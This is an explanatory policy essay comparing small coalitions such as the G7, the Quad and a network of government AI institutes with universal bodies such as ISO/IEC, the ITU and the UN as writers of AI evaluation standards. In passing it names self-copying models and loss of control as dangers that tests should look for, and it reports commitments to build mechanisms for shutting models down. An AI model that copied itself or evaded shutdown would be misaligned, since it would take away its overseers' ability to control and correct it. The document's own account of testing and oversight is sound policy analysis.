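# Minilateral coalitions and universal bodies in setting AI evaluation standards

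## What AI evaluation standards are and who sets them

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. A developer might run one before releasing a model. Government institutes, testing companies and prospective buyers, such as banks, might also run them. An evaluation standard is an agreed document on how to run, score, report or act on such tests, or on who is competent to run them. These standards matter because AI companies sell the same models in many countries, and each government wants to know what it is allowing into its market.

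Governments disagree about where to write AI evaluation standards. Some prefer small groups of countries that already work together, such as the G7. Others prefer bodies open to every country, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the United Nations. Still others want a small group to write the first version and all other countries to adopt it later.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "standard", which people use for at least four things: a method of measurement, a threshold for action, a set of duties for the developer, and an assessment of the testers. To distinguish them, suppose someone wants to know whether a new frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability then available) can help a person break into a company's computer network.

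### One cyberattack test, four kinds of standard

A measurement method sets out how to run and score a test. A recent example is *Best Practice* (2026), the first guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government AI institutes usually called "the Network". It builds on a draft that NIST, the US standards agency, released for comment in January 2026 and described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

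Under the Network's guidance, the tester first writes down the purpose of the test, such as assessing the risk of cyber misuse, and then the exact ability being tested. "Helping with a cyberattack" is too vague, since finding a flaw in a program, writing code that exploits the flaw and moving through a network unnoticed are separate skills, and NAAIMES advises testers to measure the parts of an ability separately. The tester then picks a set of tasks and checks that the best models do not already score near the maximum and that the answers have not leaked into the models' training data.

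After that the tester has to get the model to show what it can really do. Practitioners call this capability elicitation, and it means adjusting prompts, tools and settings. It is easy to cheat here without intending to. If a tester tunes the prompt on the same tasks that produce the final score, the score rises for reasons that have nothing to do with hacking. The Network therefore recommends three sets of tasks with no overlap: two to five tasks for looking around, 70 to 80 percent of the total for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent that nobody looks at until the final run. (The percentages are a rule of thumb. What usually matters is how many tasks the tester has for tuning, so a very large collection needs a smaller share.)

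In a cyber test, the most important setting may be whether the developer's safeguards are on. A model that can write an attack program may refuse and score close to zero with the safeguards on, but score high with them off. Both results are true, but they measure different things, so NAAIMES wants testers to record and justify their choice.

The scoring rule can matter just as much. One common rule, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its expected score is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p = 0.2, the average over single attempts is 20 percent, while pass@10 is about 89 percent. The higher figure matters for an attacker who can retry many times, while the lower one is probably more relevant to a company deciding whether to rely on the model for its own security work. The Network holds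 that testers comparing models should always use the same scoring rule, but may use different prompts if the aim is to find each model's best performance.

The guidance covers automated tests, in which software or another AI model grades the answers. It does not cover AI agents, which use tools over many steps, though many of its practices also apply to them. It also does not cover "uplift" studies, which compare people using the model with people who have only, say, an internet search. These gaps leave much of the original question open, because a real break-in takes many steps and whether a model can help a person is an uplift question. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the Network will give agents particular attention in its next round of guidance.

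A test result, such as a model solving 60 percent of the tasks, does not by itself determine what the developer should do. The Network deliberately leaves the interpretation of results out of its guidance. A threshold specifies the result at or above which the developer holds the model back, adds safeguards or tells a regulator. For now, developers mostly set their own thresholds in the safety frameworks they publish.

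Thresholds are harder to agree on than methods because they require a judgement about how much danger is acceptable. A policy brief, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), gives safety thresholds for frontier models as its example of a standard best left to like-minded countries, on the ground that such standards reflect the risk appetite and values of whoever writes them. The brief also groups measurement standards and performance standards together because they overlap. That grouping obscures a difference that matters when deciding who should write each standard, since two governments can agree completely on how to score a cyber test and still disagree about whether a score of 60 percent should stop a release.

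A management or process standard assesses the company rather than the model's score. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out what an organisation needs to manage its AI work responsibly. In the cyber example, an auditor would want to know who orders the test, who reads the result, who can delay the launch, and what the company does if criminals turn out to be using the model a month later. A developer could satisfy the auditor on every point and still sell a model that is very good at hacking. The certificate is useful evidence about the company's practices, but buyers can easily assume it shows more than that.

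A competence standard sets out who may test, audit or certify. ISO/IEC 42006 does this for the bodies that audit and certify companies' AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, but it is little help in choosing someone to run a hacking test. Singapore has gone further towards setting standards for testers. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, describe a programme there that accredits outside testers of AI systems. It followed strong demand for a scheme matching companies with such testers.

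Canada's AI safety institute, in a paper summarised by UK AISI, argues for as much openness as possible about how an evaluation works, but would withhold sensitive material such as cyber datasets to prevent misuse and keep the tasks out of training data. Someone still has to hold those tasks, so a competence standard for cyber testers would presumably have to cover whether they can keep material secret as well as whether they can run a test.

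Assurance is evidence, usually from someone other than the developer, that a system meets a stated requirement. Conformity assessment produces this evidence through testing, inspection, certification, and the accreditation of those who do them.

### Small coalitions and universal bodies

Many groups now work on AI rules. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) think this variety is healthy but grant that it can look incoherent. The most useful way to sort the groups is by who may join. A minilateral coalition, or small coalition for short, is a small group of states that cooperates on a chosen problem and admits others by invitation. A universal body is an organisation that any state, or any national standards body, may join on the same terms.

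The number of members is a poor guide to whether a body is a minilateral coalition or a universal one. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists ten members of the Network, including Kenya, the European Union, the United States and Japan, which makes it a small coalition. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China promotes, started with 29 countries signing its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. WAICO is nearly three times the size of the Network, but it would be universal only if any other state had the right to join on the same terms as the first 29.

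SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), writes the world's main international AI standards. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) counts 49 participating members and 26 observers. According to ISO, participating members vote, while observers can follow the work and comment. The committee is still universal, because the ISO/IEC procedural rules (2026) give every national standards body the right to take part in committee work, and each country in a joint committee has one vote. Absent countries have either chosen not to take part or lacked the money and people to do so.

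Membership of SC 42 is open to countries. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, tells its community that individual engineers have to go through a national standards body to join SC 42's working groups. International organisations can also get access as "liaisons", and ISO's list of liaisons includes the OECD, the European Commission and MLCommons.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is also universal, but it is a UN agency whose members are states, whereas ISO and IEC are private organisations whose members are standards bodies. Companies can still take part in the ITU's technical work. The difference in membership affects the working atmosphere, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* describes the ITU's setting as more politicised than that of ISO and IEC.

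Two bodies are easy to misclassify by size if one ignores the entry rule. The UN's scientific panel on AI has only 40 members, but it is a committee of a universal body. Its members are individual experts appointed by the General Assembly, where every UN member state has a vote. The Hiroshima process, which the G7 began in 2023, is closer to the reverse. It has a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a reference page by a civil society group, counts 66 countries and regions in the process's "Friends Group" of supporters as of March 2026, more than the number of countries voting in SC 42. But the G7 wrote the code, and supporting it gives these countries and regions much less say than a vote on it would.

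### How a voluntary document gains force

Almost none of these documents is binding on its own. The Network's guidance is advisory, and ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary. They gain force when someone with power over a company refers to them.

Legislators have the most direct route because they can make a standard binding by writing it into law. The European Union has done something like this for decades under its New Legislative Framework. The law states a broad requirement, standards bodies work out the details, and a company that follows the resulting standard is legally presumed to have met the requirement. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in an April 2026 policy dialogue described a chain that runs from public debate to principles, regulation, standards, assurance and sometimes certification. By that account, other jurisdictions do much the same less formally.

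A document can also gain legal weight even if no law names it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with binding legal duties. NAAIMES points out that an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test is sound in itself), external validity (its results hold outside the test) and reproducibility (someone else can repeat it). A developer that has run the cyber test now needs a way to show all three, and guidance from a network to which the EU belongs is an obvious choice.

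Public buyers can make a voluntary standard binding more quickly by writing it into their tenders. NIST wants good evaluation practice to inform decisions about buying AI, and asked procurement specialists to comment on its draft. If a ministry requires cyber test results produced according to that document, bidders have to follow it, though it remains voluntary for everyone else. Private contracts work the same way. A bank can require its AI supplier to keep an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the length of the contract, and can sue if the supplier loses it.

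Standards can also spread through market access. When a large economy requires a certificate before a product goes on sale, foreign developers have to get one too, and many will find it cheaper to build one version of the product for all markets. Some participants in the April dialogue worried that the standards under the EU's AI Act would become a worldwide benchmark in this way, through a process that organisations outside the EU can hardly influence. Trade law also gives some weight to documents that count as "international standards". ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* notes that a World Trade Organization committee has set six principles for that label.

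The more a document contains that can be checked, the more force it can carry. Companies that follow the Hiroshima code can publish reports on their practices through the OECD, and 25 organisations had done so by May 2026, according to CAIDP. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD says a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification. A government could make these reports compulsory, but it would then have descriptions of practices, some of them very informative, and still no agreed score above which a model is too good at hacking to release.

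### The main bodies compared

| Body | Members | Rule of entry | Kind of output | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US | By invitation | Guidance on test methods; joint testing | Voluntary |
| Hiroshima process | G7 countries and the EU; 66 countries and regions in the Friends Group | G7 by invitation; Friends Group for countries that support the process | Code of conduct with 11 actions; company reports through the OECD | Voluntary; a listing is not certification |
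| Quad technology working group | Australia, India, Japan, US | By invitation | Joint statements and principles | Political commitments |
| AUKUS Pillar II | Australia, UK, US | By invitation; the three can bring partners into single projects | Shared military technology and joint trials | Defence cooperation under each country's own laws |
| SC 42 | 49 voting and 26 observing national bodies | Open to any national standards body in ISO or IEC | International standards and technical reports | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them |
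| ITU | 194 states; companies and universities can join its technical work | Open to any UN member state | Technical standards called Recommendations | Voluntary unless national law adopts them |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Panel: 40 experts. Dialogue: all 193 UN member states, with other interested groups | Panel: appointment by the General Assembly. Dialogue: open to all UN members | Panel: scientific reports. Dialogue: discussion and summaries by its chairs | Not binding |

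## The case for small coalitions, and the record of the G7 and the Quad

Most governments have no frontier model to test and few people who would know how to test one. Supporters of small coalitions think the handful of states that have both should get on with writing evaluation standards without waiting for the rest. Their argument has four premises:

1. Few states hold frontier models or the skill to test them.
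2. Agreement gets harder as more parties join the talks.
3. Governments that trust each other can share results that are too sensitive to publish.
4. When members keep some benefits for themselves, outsiders have a reason to join and accept the rules.

If all four premises hold, a small group of capable, friendly states should write better standards, and do so sooner, than a body open to everyone. Each premise is at least partly true, but they don't all support the same group of states or the same kind of standard.

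### Few holders and few negotiators

Moisés Naím popularised the word "minilateralism" in a 2009 article for *Foreign Policy*, which he then edited. Global trade and climate talks had been missing their deadlines for years. Naím proposed inviting the smallest number of countries needed to have the largest possible effect on a given problem. That number depends on the problem, and he put it at about twenty for trade or greenhouse gases.

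Moisés Naím's rule for forming a coalition is to include the smallest number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact on a problem. For frontier AI that number is probably small, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the strongest models. But the rule is hard to use in defense of the G7 or the Quad, since neither includes China. A group chosen by it would have to include China and could probably leave out Italy, which is a G7 member. Defenders of the G7 are relying on a different principle, that members should trust each other.

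Agreement is harder to reach in a larger group. Ten countries make 45 pairs, and the 193 members of the UN make 18,528, by the formula n(n − 1)/2. If every pair had to settle its differences separately, the UN would have about 400 times as much bargaining to do as the group of ten. A unanimity rule adds to the difficulty. If each country independently has a 99 percent chance of accepting a draft, ten countries will all accept it about 90 percent of the time, and 193 countries about 14 percent of the time.

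Neither calculation holds in every case, because real negotiators rarely meet pair by pair. A chair circulates one draft, countries speak through regional groups, and in many bodies a majority can outvote a lone objector. The political scientist Miles Kahler observed in *Multilateralism with Small and Large Numbers* (1992) that the big open institutions built after 1945, such as the International Monetary Fund, worked for decades partly because the great powers within them did much of the hard bargaining among themselves. That history supports drafting in small groups much more than it supports keeping other countries out of the institution.

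Trust matters most when a test's results are dangerous. A report showing how a tester got a model to write working attack code would help a government protect its networks, but it would help a criminal about as much. Friendly governments can share such a report quietly, which a committee with 49 voting countries would struggle to do. This is a reason to limit who sees the results, but the method behind them can usually be public, so the need for secrecy isn't enough to decide who should write the method.

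### What a club can offer its members

The premise about benefits comes from the economics of clubs. James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) studies goods that people can share while excluding others, such as a swimming pool. Each new member lowers the cost for the others but makes the pool more crowded. The club is at its best size when the savings from adding another member would no longer outweigh the extra crowding.

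As a simple example from AI testing, suppose several governments share a secret set of cyber tasks and split the cost F of building and maintaining it equally. Each extra member adds c to every member's expected loss from leaks. With n members, each one's share of the cost plus its expected loss is F/n + cn, which is lowest when n = √(F/c). If F is 100 and c is 1, the best size is ten members. If better security cuts c to 0.25, the best size rises to twenty.

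For a published test method, c is close to zero because nobody loses anything when one more country reads the document, so the best group size has no upper limit. Club theory therefore supports keeping secret tasks within a small group and sharing public methods with everyone. This is a narrower case for small coalitions than their supporters usually want from the theory.

A small coalition also has to give outsiders a reason to join. William Nordhaus studied this problem for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). In his model, club members agreed to a minimum carbon price and charged tariffs on imports from countries that stayed out. Without a penalty of this kind, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little. An evaluation standard that anyone can download has the same weakness, since a country can use it without joining. To reward members, a coalition has to tie the standard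 to something it can withhold, most obviously access to the best models.

### The American position and the proposal at Évian

At a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces this position to the US administration's AI Action Plan. The plan's drafters objected to "burdensome regulations", to agendas that conflict with American values, and to the Chinese Communist Party's growing influence over international efforts.

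Rejecting the UN does not imply endorsing small coalitions. CSIS analysts read Kratsios as sceptical of voluntary compacts too. They describe a strategy of letting standards follow exports. If other countries use American models and chips, American practice becomes the standard without negotiation.

The positive case for a coalition came from AI executives. On 17 June 2026, about a dozen of them had lunch with the G7 leaders at their summit in Évian, France. Five days earlier, the US government had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and Anthropic had switched both off worldwide. The other leaders had therefore just seen how quickly the US could cut off their countries' access to AI models.

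Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis asked for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules and standards, according to people who spoke to CNBC, whose reporting is cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Amodei wanted members to cooperate on access to frontier models and on chip trade that excluded China. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed that the United States could lead. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a forum that sounds broader, one that "establishes globally accepted standards for testing" and gives impartial analysis of what models can do.

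OpenAI's later comments to reporters make it less clear how broad the forum would be. In Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), the company's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, describes a space for "the different democratic countries". Lehane also hoped that the standards would be a pathway to "continued access to the frontier models". This is a plain version of the club argument, in which members would write the standards together and get access to the models in return.

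An OpenAI official told Semafor that Carney compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created after the 2008 financial crisis and Carney once chaired. China belongs to the Financial Stability Board, so the comparison supports the proposal less than it seems to. The board's founders wanted to include the countries whose banks could bring down the financial system, whether or not those countries were democracies, which is much closer to Naím's rule than to Lehane's.

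### Whether the forum exists

As of early December 2026, the forum is still a proposal. The lunch produced no binding commitments, and attendees described it to reporters as more a conversation than a negotiation. French President Emmanuel Macron said that the G7 would create a platform on which "a couple of democracies" would define standards. POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* also reports that the G7 planned a ministerial meeting for September to develop the platform.

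On 21 September OpenAI was still asking for someone to lead. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for a mechanism to connect national and international frontier standards and has a section headed "The United States should lead". Two days later, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman and Amodei spoke to the UN Security Council. Altman called for common ways to measure capabilities and assess risks, and Amodei for evaluation and verification systems that states could use. The executives, at least, don't seem to have a strong preference between small and universal venues.

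Meanwhile, OpenAI said in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) credits the idea to Hassabis, who modeled it on FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, citing The Information, that the three hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.

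The companies had first wanted federal oversight of this body, but that version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. At the end of September, companies signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026) describes the accord as a "moral" commitment. A government that prefers moral commitments at home is unlikely to found a strict standards body abroad, although the United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and could revive the forum then.

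### What the Hiroshima process has produced

The G7 already has a process for advanced AI, so its record is the best available test of the case. The leaders endorsed the Hiroshima code of conduct in October 2023. Its 11 actions ask developers to:

- identify, evaluate and reduce risks before release and throughout a system's life, including by internal and independent external testing;
- watch for misuse, incidents and weaknesses after release;
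- publish what their systems can and cannot do;
- share information and report incidents;
- adopt and disclose policies for governing AI and managing risk;
- invest in security;
- help users recognise AI-generated content;
- put research on reducing risks first;
- work on the world's greatest problems, such as climate change and health;
- help develop international technical standards and adopt them where appropriate;
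- protect personal data and intellectual property.

The action on testing comes closest to an evaluation standard. It lists dangers to look for, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber abilities, and models that copy themselves. It does not specify tasks, a scoring rule or a passing score. The action on technical standards encourages companies to work with standards development organisations, including on their testing methods. So the G7, the leading small coalition, left the detailed work to other bodies from the beginning.

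The OECD launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer questions under seven headings: how they identify and evaluate risks, how they manage those risks and secure their systems, what they publish about their models, how they govern themselves and handle incidents, how they mark AI-generated content, what safety research they fund, and what they do for wider human interests. The first heading includes questions about how a company defines different kinds of risk, what testing it does and whether it uses outside experts.

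A reader can learn a lot about a company from these answers, but not much about how its model compares with another. One developer might run its cyber test with safeguards on and one attempt per task, and another with safeguards off and ten attempts. Even if both answered honestly, a reader couldn't tell from their answers which model is more dangerous.

About twenty organisations reported in the first round, so the total of 25 by May 2026 is modest growth for a scheme that is easy to join and carries no penalties. The G7 digital ministers were more upbeat when they met in Paris on 29 May 2026, citing "significantly broader private sector engagement". They commended a revised reporting framework as a way to make companies' risk assessment and reporting more coherent. Two and a half years after the code, however, they promised only to start discussions, with members of the Network and the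 OECD among others, aimed at "improving mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks".

### The commitment on common assessment methods

The leaders' summit in June seemed to go further. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, reported that the leaders unanimously agreed to share data, conduct impartial evaluations and adopt common standards for assessing AI models. If that were the whole commitment, it would be the strongest evidence for the G7 as a place to write evaluation standards.

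The official text is much narrower. In their call on protecting children online, the G7 leaders wrote that evidence-based policy benefits from "common standards in assessments methodologies of artificial intelligence models and algorithmic systems", with the stated purpose "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". That could still lead to a useful shared test, such as one of how chatbots treat a distressed teenager, but it does not commit anyone to a common method for testing whether a frontier model can help with a cyberattack.

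The leaders dealt with frontier models in a different document, the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to keep discussing the opportunities and risks of AI, and the G7's cyber expert group to share information and identify best practices, but they did not assign anyone to write evaluation standards.

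The University of Toronto's G7 Research Group gave the summit a fairly generous B for strengthening cooperation on AI risk assessment and evaluation (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met*, 2026). It based the grade on the request to finance ministers and a sentence encouraging dialogue between cybersecurity agencies. Both are cooperation in a loose sense, but neither contains anything a tester could use.

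### The Quad as a caucus

The leaders of the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) set up a working group on critical and emerging technology in March 2021. Later that year they announced contact groups on AI and on advanced communications, to work on standards and the research that comes before them. The four governments could have used these groups to write AI tests together.

The Quad's work on standards was mostly coordination. In 2022 its leaders announced an International Standards Cooperation Network and promised closer cooperation in international standards organisations such as the ITU. In May 2023 they issued the Quad Principles on Critical and Emerging Technology Standards, which support industry-led, consensus-based standards written by many kinds of participants. The four governments thus agreed on how standards bodies should work, but the principles contain no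 test method or threshold for any AI system.

Technology has stayed on the Quad's agenda, but attention has moved towards supply chains. When the foreign ministers met in July 2025, they kept critical and emerging technology as one of their four priorities, but the new project they launched was on critical minerals.

The Quad therefore helps its members coordinate inside universal bodies rather than writing evaluation standards itself. All four countries vote in SC 42, where four votes out of 49 are too few to carry a decision, but their delegations can shape a draft if they discuss it beforehand. The Quad also includes India, which the G7 only invites as a guest. But this coordination is useful only while the universal bodies keep writing the standards, so the Quad's record supports working in small groups within those bodies and gives little support for replacing them.

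### The Paris declaration

The most ambitious text so far came from talks that Macron hosted in Paris and online on 9 November 2026. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, about 50 people took part, including heads of government, researchers and leaders of the main AI companies. Its signatories committed to "establishing a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier ...". They wanted common technical standards and test methods to support the framework, with a focus on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI systems.

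They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository, which could hold test tools and results. This goes well beyond the Hiroshima reports. If two developers had to publish their cyber results in the same format, a reader could at least see whether one had tested with safeguards on and the other with them off. Much as club theory would suggest, the signatories keep the sensitive findings among themselves and publish the rest.

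The developers' own promises are weaker. They agreed to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, which leaves a reluctant company plenty of room to avoid such testing. They committed more firmly to building mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA still thought the declaration was too weak.

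The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Its list of companies includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral.

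The absences matter more for the case for small coalitions, which begins with the claim that a few states hold the models and can agree with each other. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the models, did not sign in Paris, and neither did Google or Meta. Germany and Italy were also missing, so only four of the seven G7 governments had signed.

A defender can fairly reply that the companies matter more here than the governments. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and their models most need testing. If they publish results in the agreed format, the framework will reach American models without the US government's signature. But the signatories placed safety standards under the oversight of "competent national authorities", and for OpenAI and Anthropic the main national authority is the US government.

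### Principles without enforcement

Many critics conclude from this record that small groups mainly produce documents that nobody has to obey. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US telecoms regulator, makes this objection in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Wheeler wants the G7 to take up the executives' proposal, but he wants governments and civil society to help write the standards and someone to enforce them, since a voluntary standard is "only a suggestion". He warns that a purely technical standard would make the companies look accountable and give governments an excuse to do very little.

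One possible reply is that G7 members keep their promises. The G7 Research Group finds that since 2018 members have complied with the AI commitments it assessed at an average rate of 92 percent, compared with 78 percent for all subjects since the summits began. The high rate is less impressive because the commitments are easy to meet, such as a promise to encourage dialogue. It also measures what governments did, while Wheeler is mainly worried about companies.

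A better reply is Wheeler's own example, the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. The task force has no army or court, but countries on its public blacklist find it harder and more expensive to deal with foreign banks. A small group could enforce a standard because its members controlled something that everyone else needed. Weak enforcement on AI is therefore a choice the G7 has made rather than an inherent limit of small groups.

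The events of June 2026 suggest that the power to enforce already exists, too. The US government wanted two models offline, and Anthropic took them offline "without advance notice" to users, as Bitter notes. But no common standard specified which test result would justify a suspension, who should check the result, or how much warning allies should get. A coalition could write such a standard, which would be far more valuable to the other G7 members than another code of conduct. The United States would probably be the hardest member to persuade, because the standard would bind its government first.

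Wheeler also wants the standards to cover business conduct, such as whether AI companies give app developers fair access to computing power. This may be justified, but it would make a small coalition's job much harder, because governments that can agree on how to score a cyber test may disagree sharply on competition policy.

### Who owns the standards

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, attended the Évian lunch and left with the opposite worry. He told POLITICO that the surest way for a company or country to become unassailable abroad is by "owning the standards and enforcing them". He said American companies tend to ask for trust while they set standards at home and then export them.

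Mensch did not explain how this would work, but it could plausibly happen without bad faith. Whoever writes a test decides which abilities count, in which languages, and with which tools. Companies close to the writers learn of changes early and can prepare. If the standard also defines who is competent to test, the first accredited testers will probably be in the owner's country, and foreign developers will have to send their models there. US policy gives Mensch some support, since CSIS analysts note that a July 2025 executive order on AI exports aims at worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models.

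Mistral competes with the American companies, so Mensch has an obvious interest in saying this, but he could still be right. The strongest answer to him is that Mistral may be worse off without a coalition. If the G7 writes nothing, American practice could spread through exports anyway, and France would have no part in writing it. Inside a coalition, France, Japan and Canada can at least object to a draft. The French hosts seem to have reasoned similarly at Évian, where they seated AI executives from every G7 country and from India. Mistral later signed the Paris declaration alongside OpenAI and Anthropic.

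This answer works only if the United States joins on terms that let other members change the text. Amodei and Hassabis proposed American leadership, and reports after Évian described a US-led scheme for "trusted partners". In either case, members would be rewarded with access to American models, which Washington can grant or withdraw on its own. This differs from Buchanan's swimming club, where the members own the pool jointly.

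Wheeler's demand and Mensch's worry also conflict. The more force a standard has, the more valuable it is to control, so a G7 that gave its standards more force would make Mensch's problem worse unless it first shared the writing more widely. That would mean more drafts, more vetoes and more time, which the group was kept small mainly to avoid.

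## The case for universal bodies, and the record of the UN

Supporters of universal bodies would accept more drafts and vetoes in return for standards that every country had a chance to shape. They start from the fact that AI models, and the harm people do with them, cross borders. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters in September that global coordination was indispensable because neither AI nor its risks stop at borders. Hardly anyone disputes this, and even the small group behind the Paris declaration called the opportunities and risks of frontier models "inherently global" in the text that the Government of the Netherlands published.

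Supporters of universal bodies need further arguments to get from "everyone is at risk" to "everyone should help write the standard". Suppose a criminal uses a model built in California to attack a bank in Barbados. The bank would want the developer to have tested the model properly, but a good test would protect it equally well whether the G7 or the UN had written it.

### From shared risks to shared writing

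One argument for universal bodies is that countries bound by a standard should help write it. Evaluation standards are voluntary, so they bind almost nobody. But a small country that imports all its AI gets models tested by the exporters' own methods, and it has little power to ask for different ones. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained at a UN summit in November 2026 that small states often get no chance to comment on "the rules that affect them", as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports.

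Including more countries should also improve the tests, because test writers miss dangers they have never come across. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives examples. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. A scam in East Africa might run through mobile money platforms in local languages, and a team in London could easily write a fraud test that includes neither. A machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak, mistranslated "antibiotics" and told patients that they had received intravenous insecticides.

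Another argument for universal bodies is that they can include every country with major AI developers. The panel reports that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. A coalition without China would therefore leave out the developers of about a third of these models.

This argument is weaker for models that are already public. Chinese companies release the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of their systems, and anyone can download and test these without China's agreement. But by then it is too late to hold the model back, and the panel finds that the developer of an open-weight model can do almost nothing to prevent misuse. China's participation therefore matters most for tests before release. A universal body can offer China a seat, but it can't force China or any other country to take part.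 If the United States stayed away, the standard would not cover the developers of more than half of the 2025 models.

The last argument is that countries without testing institutes need evaluations they can trust. According to the panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. The panel warns that without independent testing, assurance depends largely on "developer goodwill".

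A ministry in such a country could rely on results from the American institute, but that institute belongs to a government that wants to export American models, so a foreign buyer has some reason to doubt them. A body in which the buyer's country has a vote would not have this particular conflict of interest, though it would still need to be good at testing.

### Who makes the case, and why

Guterres argues mostly from safety. In a July 2026 speech in Geneva, published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he said that when countries agree on how to test systems, "safety travels with the technology", and that when they don't, incompatible rules raise costs and protect no one. He asked for common baselines for frontier systems and "common methods to evaluate and verify risks". In Barbados, he also warned that power was moving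 from states to a small number of companies and people, and admitted that the UN was not adequately equipped for this.

In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke, a former UN negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares AI with tax and debt. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, shaped the current deal on where multinational companies pay tax, and creditors largely shaped the system for handling government debt. Developing countries are now trying to change both through the UN, and finding it painful. By going to the UN early on AI, they hope to avoid depending on technology and rules that they did not help to develop. Arthur Mensch has a similar worry about American companies owning the standards, but Oweke wants to settle the question in a forum with many more countries.

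Mottley wants control as well as a say. Asked at the November summit whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier company's models in an emergency, she said yes, and that it had to be a condition of the sale. In Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), she also says that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. This demand for control is a little at odds with a call for common tests.

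China's reasons are partly industrial. At the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva in July, its minister of industry and information technology, Li Lecheng, called for "openness and inclusiveness" and for countries to "jointly build a global industrial ecosystem" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). China also gains influence at the ITU. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a Recommendation on benchmarking foundation models (large, broadly trained models that developers adapt to many uses), and a Chinese state-backed academy leads work to turn it into a working test system. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs an ITU study group on cybersecurity, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while the Chinese "have planned it". China promotes WAICO as well, so it is not relying on the UN alone.

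Officials at the standards bodies ask for less than Guterres does. Philippe Metzger, the secretary-general of the IEC, told Stokel-Walker that international standards give a company credibility and access to markets, and make it "more bankable". Bilel Jamoussi, a senior ITU standards official, called such standards the most practical place to start cooperating on AI. The ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, thought binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

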